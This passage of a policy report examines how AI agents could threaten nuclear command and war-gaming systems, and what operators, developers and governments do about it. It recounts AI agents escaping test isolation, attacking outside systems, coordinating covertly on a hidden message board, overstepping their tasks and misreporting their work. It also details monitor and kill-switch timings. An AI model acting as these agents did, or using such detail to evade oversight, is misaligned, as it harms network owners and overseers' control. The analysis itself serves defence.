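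An intruder could cause the same failure on purpose without forging anything, simply by removing a label or copying a file from an exercise folder into an operational one. The resulting report would have a real author and the right format, and it would be consistent with the other reports from the same exercise because professional staff had written them to be consistent. Marking a genuine warning as part of an exercise could be just as harmful, because officers might ignore the warning, and so might an AI agent already inclined to mistake real systems for a test.

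Some tools could act without a person reading their output first. Eurasia Review points out that an AI agent used in training, if it had access to live messaging or equipment controls, could affect real operations by mistake or because someone had given it misleading instructions. Exercises often use real aircraft, ships and radios, so armed forces cannot simply keep every training tool away from real equipment.

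The hypothetical chain is easier to believe after the spring of 2026, when the US military reportedly began an operation against a Chinese ship because of a false AI finding that looked like an official report. That error did not come from an exercise, and an officer who questioned it could presumably have checked the original intercepts. This kind of check saved NORAD's officers in 1979, but it becomes harder as more summaries separate the officer from the source.

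### When an enemy reads the exercise

An adversary may also doubt that an event labelled as an exercise is only an exercise. In November 1983, Soviet forces took unusual readiness measures during Able Archer, a NATO command-post exercise that ended in a simulated nuclear war. A later American intelligence review, summarised by Eurasia Review, concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared the exercise was cover for a real attack, but it could not establish how serious that fear was.

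The organisers had accidentally added to the risk. According to the National Security Archive, an American report written after the exercise mentions "slips of the tongue" in which people called B-52 bomber flights "strikes". The report expressed concern about how Soviet listeners might have interpreted this.

A modern spy agency could make the same mistake with stolen files. If its hackers copied thousands of documents from an exercise network and its analysts used AI to summarise them, the summaries might present an invented order to prepare a nuclear strike as real. The government that stole the order would then have reason to fear an attack, but could not easily ask about it without admitting the theft. The victim would not know there was a misunderstanding to correct. An AI agent that passed exercise files to someone else, or published them, could create the same problem without any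 state planning it.

### Wouldn't people notice?

A single bad war game probably does no harm, because war games are advisory. No president would launch missiles because of a simulation's result. Planners usually run many games before they change a plan, and experienced people examine the results.

Repeating a game protects against bad luck, however, but not against a wrong number used in every run. If someone had changed the interceptors' success rate from 0.8 to 0.9, a thousand runs would give an average very close to one missile getting through, and planners would be more confident in the wrong answer than after a single run. Repeating the game with different software, figures from a separate source or human players would help far more, but armed forces may be tempted to run one simulation thousands of times instead because AI makes that easy.

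Human review works best against results that surprise people. If a game's results implied that an air force should abandon its main strategy, staff would examine them closely, and somebody would probably find the altered number. Staff would pay much less attention to results that confirmed what they already believed. An intruder could therefore most easily get away with changes that leave an existing mistake in place, such as too much faith in missile defence. This limits what corruption could achieve, but overconfidence is a serious mistake for a nuclear-armed state.

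The advisory role of war games is also less reassuring if commanders have no time to think. They may then rely on what they learned from a corrupted game years earlier, even if no one consults its results.

Reviewers have a better chance of catching invented events, because a real missile strike leaves evidence that an exercise does not. A telephone call to the supposed target would usually show whether a strike had happened. The danger is greatest when a report is hard to check, such as one about an enemy's intentions or the movement of a hidden missile, and when officers think they have only minutes to act.

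Few attacks on war games are publicly known. The closest case is Kimsuky's attack on the South Korean company. People carried it out, and the police found that it had yielded no military information. The thefts of 2016 involved war plans, and the NORAD incidents were accidents. No public report describes anyone, human or AI, altering the result of a military game. It is hard to know how reassuring this is, because armed forces rarely publish their games and would have little reason to disclose tampering. The police needed months to trace the code on the South Korean company's computer. An intruder who altered a single number and then deleted its tools might leave much less evidence.

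## What can the operators of nuclear and war-gaming systems do?

Operators can try to keep intruders out, and they can arrange their systems to limit what an intruder can do once inside. Nuclear forces have done both for decades, but their engineers designed the safeguards mostly to deal with broken equipment, disloyal staff and human spies. Some of these safeguards also work well against an AI agent, but others rely on assumptions that an agent could violate.

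### Air gaps and one-way links

Few air gaps are complete. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) point out in *The HACMS program* that people periodically connect many supposedly isolated systems, often with a USB drive, to update the software. Operators who never did this would be unable to fix the flaws in their original software.

A one-way link lets operators move data while keeping part of the protection of an isolated network. A common design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other, with no equipment for sending anything back. A warning centre could use an outward link to share its picture of the situation with other headquarters without giving an intruder there a way to reach the centre through the link. An inward link could bring intelligence reports into a classified network without letting any files out.

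An inward-only link could still carry harmful code, but an AI agent outside would find it awkward to use. Agents work by trying something, reading the result and trying again, and no results would come back over the link. The agent would have to rely on a self-contained program like Stuxnet.

The protection of a one-way link comes from its physical design, so an attacker can't defeat it by finding a software flaw. The drawback is that the sender never learns whether a message arrived. That hardly matters for a stream of radar readings, because another reading follows almost at once. But officers can't confer about a warning over a one-way link, so a nuclear force will always need some two-way connections.

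### Checks on suppliers and incoming code

Before software enters a classified network, staff can check its digital signature, run it on an isolated copy of the network and have someone other than its author read the code. Each of these checks can miss malicious code. A signature shows who released a program and that nobody has changed it since, but the malicious SolarWinds update had a valid signature because the attackers tampered with it before the company signed it. A program can also run normally in a trial and malfunction later, and people reading a large update will miss things.

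A stronger check is to have two teams build the program separately from the same source code and compare the results. Any unexplained difference suggests that somebody tampered with one of the builds. The comparison would probably have exposed the SolarWinds attack, which happened while the company was building its update. It wouldn't expose malicious lines in the source code itself, where an AI agent that writes code for a contractor could put them.

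These checks take a lot of skilled labour. American nuclear weapons sites have too many subcontractors for anyone to examine every delivery this closely. Operators can reduce the work by refusing features they don't need. They can also assume that some of what they buy is hostile and build the system to contain it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried that approach on real vehicles.

### Software with mathematical proofs

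Testing runs a program on only some of its possible inputs. A message of just 64 bits has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible values, and a computer testing a billion of them every second would need nearly 600 years to finish. Formal methods treat the program as a mathematical object, so a proof can cover every possible input. Engineers write down exactly what the program must do or must never do, prove that it complies, and usually have a computer check the proof.

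DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) applied formal methods to several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A Red Team of professional hackers first attacked the original versions and hijacked the quadcopter in flight. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers were confident that nobody could hack the helicopter. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, reports that the Red Team compromised it within an hour.

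The engineers then rebuilt much of the software. They wrote about 80,000 lines of code for the quadcopter using methods that rule out common memory errors, and proved that the software would ignore any malformed or unauthenticated message. The Red Team had the source code, the design documents and six weeks, but could not break in by radio.

For the next round, the engineers divided each vehicle's mission computer into two compartments, one for the critical code and one for ordinary, unproven camera software. They separated the two with seL4, a small operating-system core with a proof that a program in one compartment can't interfere with the other. The researchers gave the Red Team full administrative control of the camera's compartment at the start. The hackers could wreck the camera software, but in six weeks they could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight. DARPA repeated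 the test on the helicopter in flight, with two pilots aboard.

The programme also tried attacks through maintenance and suppliers, and left some dangers outside its guarantees:

| Attack on the rebuilt vehicles | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Infected maintenance device plugged into the helicopter | Failed |
| Malicious camera software from a supplier | Could not make the helicopter leave its permitted area |
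| Jamming the radio | Can't be prevented; the vehicle follows a preset procedure |
| Commands sent with a stolen user identity | The vehicle obeys |
| Tampering with the hardware | Outside the trials |

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that hackers at DEF CON, a large security conference, could likewise later break into the quadcopter's camera software but could not get from there to the flight controls.

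HACMS is good evidence that careful design can contain an intruder who is already inside. DARPA's statement that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their compartment is true only if the proof's assumptions hold, including that the hardware works correctly. The Red Team itself concluded that the vehicles resisted "most forms of attack". The helicopter's flight computer also kept a commercial operating system that had no proof. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

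Today's AI agents can try many more attacks in six weeks than the human Red Team could. This makes a proof especially attractive, because it doesn't get weaker as attackers get better. An agent would have to attack something the proof doesn't cover, perhaps by stealing an authorised user's identity. Faults can also occur outside what the proof covers. A broken chip caused the false alarm of June 1980, so even perfect software on that computer might have sent the same false numbers.

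The main obstacle is the amount of labour required. seL4 has roughly 10,000 lines of code. Fisher and colleagues report that its makers spent two person-years designing and writing it, 11 proving it correct and nine improving their tools. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, calculates that this is about half a day of one person's work per line. At that rate, a system with a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. Few people have the necessary skills, either. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) maintains that its tools could secure nearly all existing and future Pentagon systems, but acknowledges that some methods require a high level of expertise and that the tools are less polished than ordinary ones.

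AI is lowering this cost, because agents can now write security software and prove much of it correct with far less human supervision. But when the checks were weak, an agent tried to bypass them and reported success. People still have to decide what the software should do, because a proof that it meets its description is no use if the description is wrong.

Nuclear forces don't need to formally verify every system. Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues, in *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls*, a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories, note that weapons' digital controls have stricter requirements than most devices but are often simpler, which should make a proof more manageable. Communications are another good candidate for proof. Wick (2020), in *Formal Methods for NC3 Systems*, urged designers of new nuclear command protocols to supply a specification that a computer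 can run, and called the use of proof critical.

The code that reads incoming data may deserve attention first, because DARPA links roughly 80% of the software flaws in a widely used public catalogue to such code. If the code at the receiving end of a one-way link were proven correct, it could reject any file that didn't fit a strict format, but it would not catch a false report in the correct format.

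Adoption of formal methods has been slow. DARPA dates its breakthrough to 2016, but Shull's *Provable Security*, a Pentagon presentation from May 2026, was still about developing a strategy for their wider use.

### Finding and fixing flaws with AI

Defenders can also use AI agents to look for flaws before attackers find them. The agent searches the code and suggests a fix, which people then test and install. The search can be quick, as Anthropic's Mythos reportedly found weaknesses in highly secure American systems within hours. Testing and installing are slower, and rushing them can break a working system.

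Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. But organisations were rushing to fix flaws that AI had found, and the US director of national intelligence blamed this work for the outage at the NSA, which has some of the best computer security staff in the world. Hurried patching may not explain any of the other failures, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

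How long should operators test a fix? Let $h$ be the chance that an attacker uses the flaw on a given day, and $I$ the harm this would do. Let $b$ be the amount by which another day of testing lowers the chance that the fix breaks something, and $O$ the harm from the breakdown. Another day of testing is worthwhile if

$$b\,O > h\,I.$$

Suppose another day of testing a fix lowers the chance of a breakdown by one percentage point, and a breakdown would do a tenth as much harm as an intrusion. The operators should keep testing if the chance of an attack is below 0.1% a day. An office network on the internet often faces a higher chance than that, so its operators should install fixes quickly. An isolated warning centre usually faces a lower one, and an outage there is also more harmful because officers might mistake it for the start of an attack. If the operators find an intruder inside the warning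 centre, the chance of an attack rises sharply, and waiting becomes more dangerous than installing the fix with less testing.

Operators can limit the harm from a bad fix by installing each fix on the backup system first and watching that system for a while before they change the main one. They should also tell the officers on duty about the work, so that the officers don't have to guess why a display has gone dark.

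### Sensors, locks and backups

Requiring two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack is the main protection against a false warning, provided an intruder can't falsify both. Newer software could make that harder to guarantee. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Pathfinder, a tool at NORAD that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Operators can assess threats faster with it than when the data was in separate systems, but an intruder who got into Pathfinder might be able to alter all the combined data at once. NORAD can guard against this by keeping displays that take data directly from the sensors, even though they cost money and usually seem redundant. In November 1979, displays of this kind showed within minutes that an apparent attack was false.

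The two-person rule requires two people to act together to take a dangerous action, so one disloyal or mistaken person can't take it alone. An agent that had stolen one officer's login would face the same obstacle. Operators could extend the rule to computer administration by requiring two people on separate devices to approve any change to a warning system. Repairs would then take longer and need more staff. The rule also gives little protection when both people rely on the same information, because two officers looking at one forged display will probably agree.

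Coded launch authorisation uses an electronic lock that keeps a weapon from being used until the crew receives and enters a code. American missile submarines went without such locks for decades. A Pentagon committee considered adding them in 1992, and the work was complete in 1996 or 1997, according to the *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). NTI is a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. Locks stop both a rogue crew and an intruder who can send messages but doesn't have the code. But a crew with a genuine order can't launch if the code never arrives.

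The committee also studied devices that would let the United States destroy its own missiles after launch. These could stop a missile launched by mistake, which nobody can recall today. But an intruder who stole the destruct codes might be able to disarm the country during a war. The public doesn't know what the Pentagon did about the idea.

Backup links protect best against lost contact when they use different technology from the main link, as NORAD's backup computer did after the 1980 false alarms. This variety is expensive because each system needs its own spare parts, technicians and training. Modernisation programmes are under constant pressure to save money by using one standard product everywhere, which brings back the danger of a shared flaw.

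More time to decide would make every other check more useful. Giving up launch on warning would gain the most time, at the risk of losing many land-based missiles. Officers could gain a few minutes without any change of policy. In June 1980, they took 32 minutes to close the incident, and might have saved much of that time if comparing the display with the sensors had been near the top of their checklists.

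### Labels, logins and staged mistakes in war games

In war games, the main aim is to stop invented events and permissions granted for the exercise from reaching real operations. Eurasia Review proposes that armed forces test the boundary between the exercise and real operations before they accept an AI tool for exercises. The proposal is plausible, but no published trial shows how well it would work.

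A provenance label records where a report came from and whether it is real or invented. A label written as a line of text can get lost in an AI summary, so a label controlled by the file storage system would be more durable. That system could track which documents an assistant had read and, if any came from an exercise, mark everything the assistant then wrote as exercise material. The assistant could not remove the mark. The operational network would check the labels and treat any report without one as unverified, so losing a label would cause a delay rather than a false alarm.

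This rule would sometimes mark a genuine assessment as fiction because it drew on a single exercise document, and officers might then ignore it. Someone therefore needs the authority to remove a label after confirming that the event really happened. Eurasia Review warns that human approval doesn't help if nobody has checked whether the event was real. Labels also have to stay attached when allies exchange files, so NATO's 32 members would have to agree on a format and change their software to use it.

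Separate credentials are a simpler measure. An agent in a war game would have a login that didn't work on operational systems, so neither an agent that tried to win by going outside the game nor an intruder who stole the login could use it there. If an exercise used real ships or radios, the permission would list the approved actions, name the person responsible and expire at a set time. Telling an agent that everything is "exercise only" is not enough, as Claude showed when it attacked real systems during exercises that were supposed to be offline. The main drawback of expiring credentials is the administrative work, although a login that expired at the wrong moment could also halt an exercise.

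The organisers could then test these boundaries by making mistakes on purpose. They might remove a label, insert contradictory reports, resend an old briefing, or direct a simulated order towards a protected operational system. Eurasia Review suggests recording what the software blocked, what reached a person, and how quickly people regained control. It also suggests checking whether later tasks kept running after the agent that started them had stopped, which is easy to overlook when several agents pass work to one another.

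A handful of such trials would reveal bad procedures but could not show that good ones were reliable. If staff miss a fraction $m$ of false events, the chance that they catch $n$ in a row is

$$(1-m)^n.$$

Staff who miss 10% of false events would still catch ten in a row about 35% of the time. The organisers would need 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that staff miss fewer than 10% of false events, and about 300 to be equally confident that they miss fewer than 1%. Armed forces could run that many trials only by making them routine, and staff who see many false events may start to assume that a real one is another test. The trials should therefore use a copy of the operational network and never the live warning displays.

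Some officers will object that these controls would make exercises slow and artificial. Eurasia Review proposes keeping the scenarios as demanding as possible and restricting only what their results can authorise outside the game. This seems right for labels and credentials, because an invented enemy can still convince players even if the network won't forward reports about it.

### Should AI help to defend nuclear command?

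Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that the Pentagon was already incorporating AI into NC3 cybersecurity, although nuclear uses had a lower priority than planning and intelligence analysis. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, argued in 2024 that NC3 had to adopt AI to become more resilient to adversaries, according to Breaking Defense. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) published a similar argument, on the condition that people keep meaningful control.

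Speed is the best argument for using AI to monitor these systems. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated network in a median of about 15 hours, and a human team can't read every record on a large network in that time. Mishra and Reiner explain that AI can also predict when equipment will fail. Engineers could then replace parts before they break, which would make leaders less likely to mistake a breakdown for an attack.

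The argument against an AI defender is that it adds a large, complicated piece of software to the network. Its supplier has to deliver updates, any of which could carry something harmful. It needs access to the systems it protects, which makes it worth taking over. It also reads material that an intruder may have written, and instructions hidden in that material can redirect it. Even without an intruder, it might overstep its task, as other agents did in 2026.

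People may also trust an AI defender too much. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns about automation bias, the tendency of people who often work with AI to stop monitoring its decisions closely. An officer with a good AI monitor might take the absence of an alert as proof that nobody has broken in.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has tried to get nuclear officials and AI specialists to work through these questions together. Sixty officials, technical experts and others attended its workshop in April 2025 (IST, *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields*, 2025). In December 2025 it announced four working groups, on competition between states, views from around the world, technical progress, and norms and governance (*AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2*). IST presented its findings at Strategic Command's symposium in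 summer 2026, when Cortino still described them as emerging (*IST at STRATCOM*, 2026).

In their primer for IST's workshop, Mishra and Reiner explain why the past record of AI in NC3 is only mildly reassuring. The AI there has been narrow, with each tool built for one task. Planners preferred tools whose reasoning they could check, and many of these follow fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same output. The agents that can now hunt for intruders are much more general and less predictable. Operators can infer little about how such an agent would behave from years of safe experience with a program that recognises rocket plumes.

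*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) offers criteria for choosing lower-risk uses of AI. The stakes should be small, businesses should already use the same kind of tool, and people should have time to review its output and a clear way to judge its performance. Operators should also be able to isolate the tool and limit the harm if it fails. An agent that searches a copy of NC3 software for flaws meets most of these criteria, but one that blocks suspicious messages on the live network does not. It acts before anyone can review its decision, and a mistaken block could cut a leader off from the forces.

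NC3 may also need a live AI defender less than other networks do. Launch orders and many warning messages follow a small number of strict formats. A simple filter that rejects messages in any other format could provide much of the protection, and engineers could prove that it behaves correctly, as they did for the HACMS quadcopter. AI would be more useful on the office and factory networks of the nuclear enterprise, where normal activity varies too much for a simple filter and a mistake does less harm.

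If operators want AI to watch NC3 itself, they could send it a copy of the traffic over a one-way link. The AI could alert a person but could not change anything on the network. An intruder who deceived the AI could hide for longer, which is still a serious danger, but could not use it to send orders or alter a warning.

### Fail-safe reviews

Operators can commission a fail-safe review, in which independent experts examine how a nuclear force could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. Outside experts may find faults that the people who run the system every day miss.

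The committee that considered locks for submarines in 1992 carried out such a review. Defence Secretary Dick Cheney set it up, and Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, led it. The committee heard from experts outside the government, had teams play the attacker, and took account of dissenting views. Most of its findings are still classified, so the submarine locks are the clearest public evidence of its effect.

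Congress ordered another review in the 2022 defence authorisation act. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* explains that NTI worked with Congress to secure the review, and that it ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress. No findings appear to be public. The reviewers could not have considered cases of AI agents breaking into outside systems unprompted, which began two years after they finished.

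In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues for a new generation of fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behaved as their designers intended, that people made the important judgments, and that testing could show whether a technology worked. Williams thinks AI may have undermined all of these assumptions. Developers of advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models.

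Williams also thinks that keeping a human in the loop is not enough. AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations, so it can shape what leaders believe before they make any nuclear decision. If AI speeds up a crisis so much that people need AI to keep up, it is unclear how much control they really have. A review would therefore have to cover AI across the whole nuclear enterprise, not just in the launch system. It would also have to look for unapproved AI, such as the coding agent that a contractor reportedly connected to NIPRNet.

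A country can carry out one of these reviews without negotiating with its rivals, and the reviews are cheap compared with new satellites or missiles. NTI has held workshops on them with experts and officials from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. But NTI has campaigned for the reviews for years, so it is not a neutral judge of their value, and secrecy makes it difficult for anyone else to judge. A government can ignore even an excellent review without the public finding out.

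Reviews also go out of date. The 1992 and 2022 reviews were 30 years apart, while the most capable AI models now change several times a year. Smaller reviews would be more useful if operators had to hold one whenever they installed an AI tool or connected two previously separate networks.

Under a separate proposal in War on the Rocks, states would set a maximum acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch, much as regulators of civil nuclear power set safety targets, and judge the whole system by its performance. This would give reviewers a numerical standard and discourage operators from treating a human in the loop as sufficient by itself. However, it would be difficult to show that a force meets the target. No country is known to have launched a nuclear missile by accident in more than 60 years, but by the same arithmetic as in the exercise trials, that record rules out only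 a rate above about 5% a year, which is far higher than any sensible limit.

Reviewers would instead have to estimate the system's risk by analysing its parts, as engineers do for reactors. This works fairly well for components that fail at random. But Fisher and colleagues point out that an intelligent attacker can deliberately drive a system into the conditions in which it fails, so past failure rates are a poor guide to the risk from an intruder. A review could still use such estimates to compare two designs, or to find the one safeguard that all the others depend on.

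## What can AI developers and national governments do?

Operators can stop an AI agent only once it has reached their networks, but developers can act earlier because the most capable agents run on computers that a few companies control. Governments can set rules for those companies. Developers and governments both tightened their safeguards after the break-ins of summer 2026, though how much this helps a nuclear force depends on whose agent is attacking.

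### Keeping agents offline during training and tests

OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face in July, now trains its most capable models without live internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, explains that the company restricts what a model can do on its own machine and cuts the whole computer cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to escape these restrictions so that engineers can find the gaps first. A model must pass one safety review before employees use it for practical work and another before release.

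Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations in October. It has also added a program that monitors for attempts by a model to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

These measures address the cause of many of the summer's incidents, which was that agents had internet access nobody thought they had. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports that Anthropic traced three of its cases to one misconfiguration by Irregular, a contractor that tests models, and that Meta blamed Irregular for a similar error in an incident of its own. Irregular says it has fixed the problem and is writing new standards for safe testing. If several developers rely on one contractor,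 a single mistake there can expose all their models at once.

Isolation can fail even when a company takes it seriously. On 20 September, after OpenAI rebuilt its research systems, a model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and gained limited internet access. It used this access to query a public chatbot, with no obvious harm. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November statement.

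The isolation mostly ends once OpenAI's own staff start using a model for ordinary work. The model can then reach much more of the internet, along with the company's code and messages, and OpenAI relies more on the model's training to keep it within bounds. An agent without internet access is of limited use, so OpenAI has little choice. But OpenAI's agents probed several US government websites during mostly routine research, so ordinary work carries some of the same danger as hacking tests.

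### How quickly can a developer halt an agent?

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to continue. If a researcher or a monitoring program withdraws permission, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses every request.

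CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after someone or something has decided to stop the job. The total time is

$$T = t_{\text{alert}} + t_{\text{judge}} + t_{\text{halt}},$$

where $t_{\text{alert}}$ is the time from the agent's escape to an alert, $t_{\text{judge}}$ the time needed to decide whether the alert is genuine, and $t_{\text{halt}}$ the time needed to stop the model. The safeguard works if $T$ is shorter than the time the agent needs to do harm.

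OpenAI has published figures for all three. It replayed the records of the July attack through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* notes that this was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Under rules from August, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false, and should otherwise pause the activity. The total is about an hour, of which the 35 seconds are only about 1%. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through AISI's hardened network took more than five hours, so a pause after an hour would probably come soon enough to protect a target of that kind.

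A replay is an easy test, though, because the designers already know what the attack looked like. The September escape is better evidence. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This was a great improvement on the spring, when agents used a secret message board throughout May and June without OpenAI's staff noticing. The staff spotted a first escape and cleaned up the system, but missed a second one two days later. OpenAI has not disclosed how often its new alerts are false, and too many false alerts may lead people to dismiss them. The monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the cost of running the models it covers, so a company under financial pressure might want to cut it.

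Halting a model does not undo what it has already done. CIOL notes that the rest of a research job can keep running after the model stops. A small program that an agent left in someone else's network could also keep running, as Stuxnet did without direction from its makers. The owner of a nuclear network would therefore have to search for such programs even after the developer had switched off the agent.

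Armed forces that install agents themselves need their own power to halt them. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which the buyer orders an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer access any system and has left nothing running. The buyer should run the drill before giving the agent real access, and should include several agents working together, because the agents in the July attack did things as a group that tests of single agents would have missed. The drill looks like one of the cheapest measures a military could take, and it doesn't have to wait for a law or treaty.

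### Restricting the most capable models

Anthropic limits access to its model that is best at hacking. In November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research, which have to apply for access.

The split should stop an impatient criminal who has no better model, but a determined state may get around it. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reports that in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group got past the safeguards on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and that the group's targets included government agencies. Anthropic could at least see the attack, because the agent's model ran on the company's service.

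Restrictions also keep a useful tool from some defenders. A weapons laboratory could presumably get Mythos, but a small subcontractor like Sol Oriens, which criminals broke into in 2021, might not qualify or might never apply.

Developers can also decide not to release a model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi recounts that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn because tests showed it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go beyond its task without asking, sometimes by using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. The second fault matters more to the owner of a military network. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base. thezvi observes that the decision left Anthropic in a strong position. A company that expects to lose customers to a rival has a reason to be less careful next time. Google,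 OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which could reduce this competitive pressure if all three accept its rules.

Developers could explicitly forbid their agents to touch nuclear and military systems. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "Nuclear and Radiological" among the areas it is researching, but that category describes a dangerous ability and does not name forbidden targets. An explicit rule would be worth having because the agents in the 2026 incidents did not respect limits that nobody had stated. However, an agent could break the rule without knowing that it had entered a nuclear system. Defenders also sometimes want an agent to attack such systems, as US intelligence agencies did when they tested Mythos on classified networks, so the rule would need exceptions, and an attacker could pretend to qualify for one.

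### Government vetting and the Anthropic directive

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on the most advanced AI systems. According to the Associated Press, it sets up a framework under which the federal government can spend up to a month examining a model's national security risks before its public release. Developers take part voluntarily. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced the framework in August but decided not to publish it.

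There is a reasonable case for secrecy, because publishing the tests would show rivals what worries the government and let developers train their models to pass. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from judging whether the tests cover anything like a warning network. A bigger problem is that vetting before release can come too late. The July attack involved an unreleased model and took place inside OpenAI's own research systems, so even good pre-release tests would not have prevented it.

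On 12 June the government took a more forceful measure, ordering Anthropic under export control law to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it could not reliably tell which were foreign. It said the government's security concern did not warrant such a step.

The ban did not last long. On 26 June the government let a small group of American partners use Mythos again, according to an AFP report in Boursorama's *Le directeur de la CIA compare l'IA de pointe*. Fable returned on 1 July, after Anthropic accepted new conditions on security and supervision, which KultureGeek's *Le patron de la CIA compare l’IA de pointe* does not describe further. OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved customers. The next month a GPT-5.6 model took part in the attack on Hugging Face from inside OpenAI,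 where the approval requirement for customers did not apply.

More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to withdraw the directive. Many of them regularly used other models, some open-source, for security work, so they doubted that the ban would deprive attackers of much. They also thought it dangerous to take away good defensive tools while America's adversaries were advancing quickly. Both arguments seem sound for ordinary networks. They are a little weaker for nuclear ones, since a slightly better model might make the difference against a hardened target, but there is no public evidence on whether it does.

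The directive may also have encouraged other countries to build their own models. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* endorses a Fortune headline about "a global scramble for sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls itself. If those efforts succeed, more governments will have capable agents that American rules don't cover.

CIA director John Ratcliffe defended the tougher approach by comparing the abilities of the best models to "digital nuclear weapons". The comparison suggests how seriously the government takes these abilities, but it is a poor guide to controlling the models. A state that wants a bomb has to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them.

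### Incident reports and late discovery

On 16 October three American agencies published voluntary practices for "control incidents": the technical standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* explains that in a control incident a highly capable agent, without being told to by an operator or adversary, takes a significant action that breaches the limits of its task or of human oversight. The practices mainly concern training and evaluation.

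The definition is useful because it separates stray agents from hostile ones, and a government that finds an intruder in its nuclear network needs to know which kind it is. Eurasia Review proposes that developers also report near misses, using a common format that covers the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and its effects. Investigators could then compare a new intrusion with earlier ones.

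AI developers have some legal duties in addition to their voluntary practices. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the European Union's AI Act, and its scope depends on legal thresholds of computing power. Such thresholds cover the largest models but could miss an agent built from several smaller ones.

A duty to report incidents helps only after someone has discovered the incident. Anthropic took about seven months to find the intrusion by Claude Opus 4.6. Even if a law had required a report within three days of discovery, the victim would have waited about seven months for it, and a nuclear crisis would probably be over by then.

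Searching old records is slow because harmful cases are so rare. Anthropic went through 481 million transcripts to find four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If a search program wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 100,000 (an invented rate), people would have had to check about 4,800 false alarms to find those four cases. Developers can do this over several weeks, but not in the hour after a general asks whether the intruder in a warning network is one of their models.

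Searching for one particular intrusion would be quicker. If a military gave a developer the time of the break-in and the addresses involved, the developer could look for matching activity in any records it had kept. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general have already told OpenAI to retain its records of the summer's incidents. A general duty to keep searchable records, with staff on call to answer urgent requests, might do more for nuclear safety than a tighter reporting deadline. However, a military would have to reveal something about a secret network to make a request. The US–China channel for AI incidents, announced in September, would also be limited, because neither government can pass on what its companies have not found.

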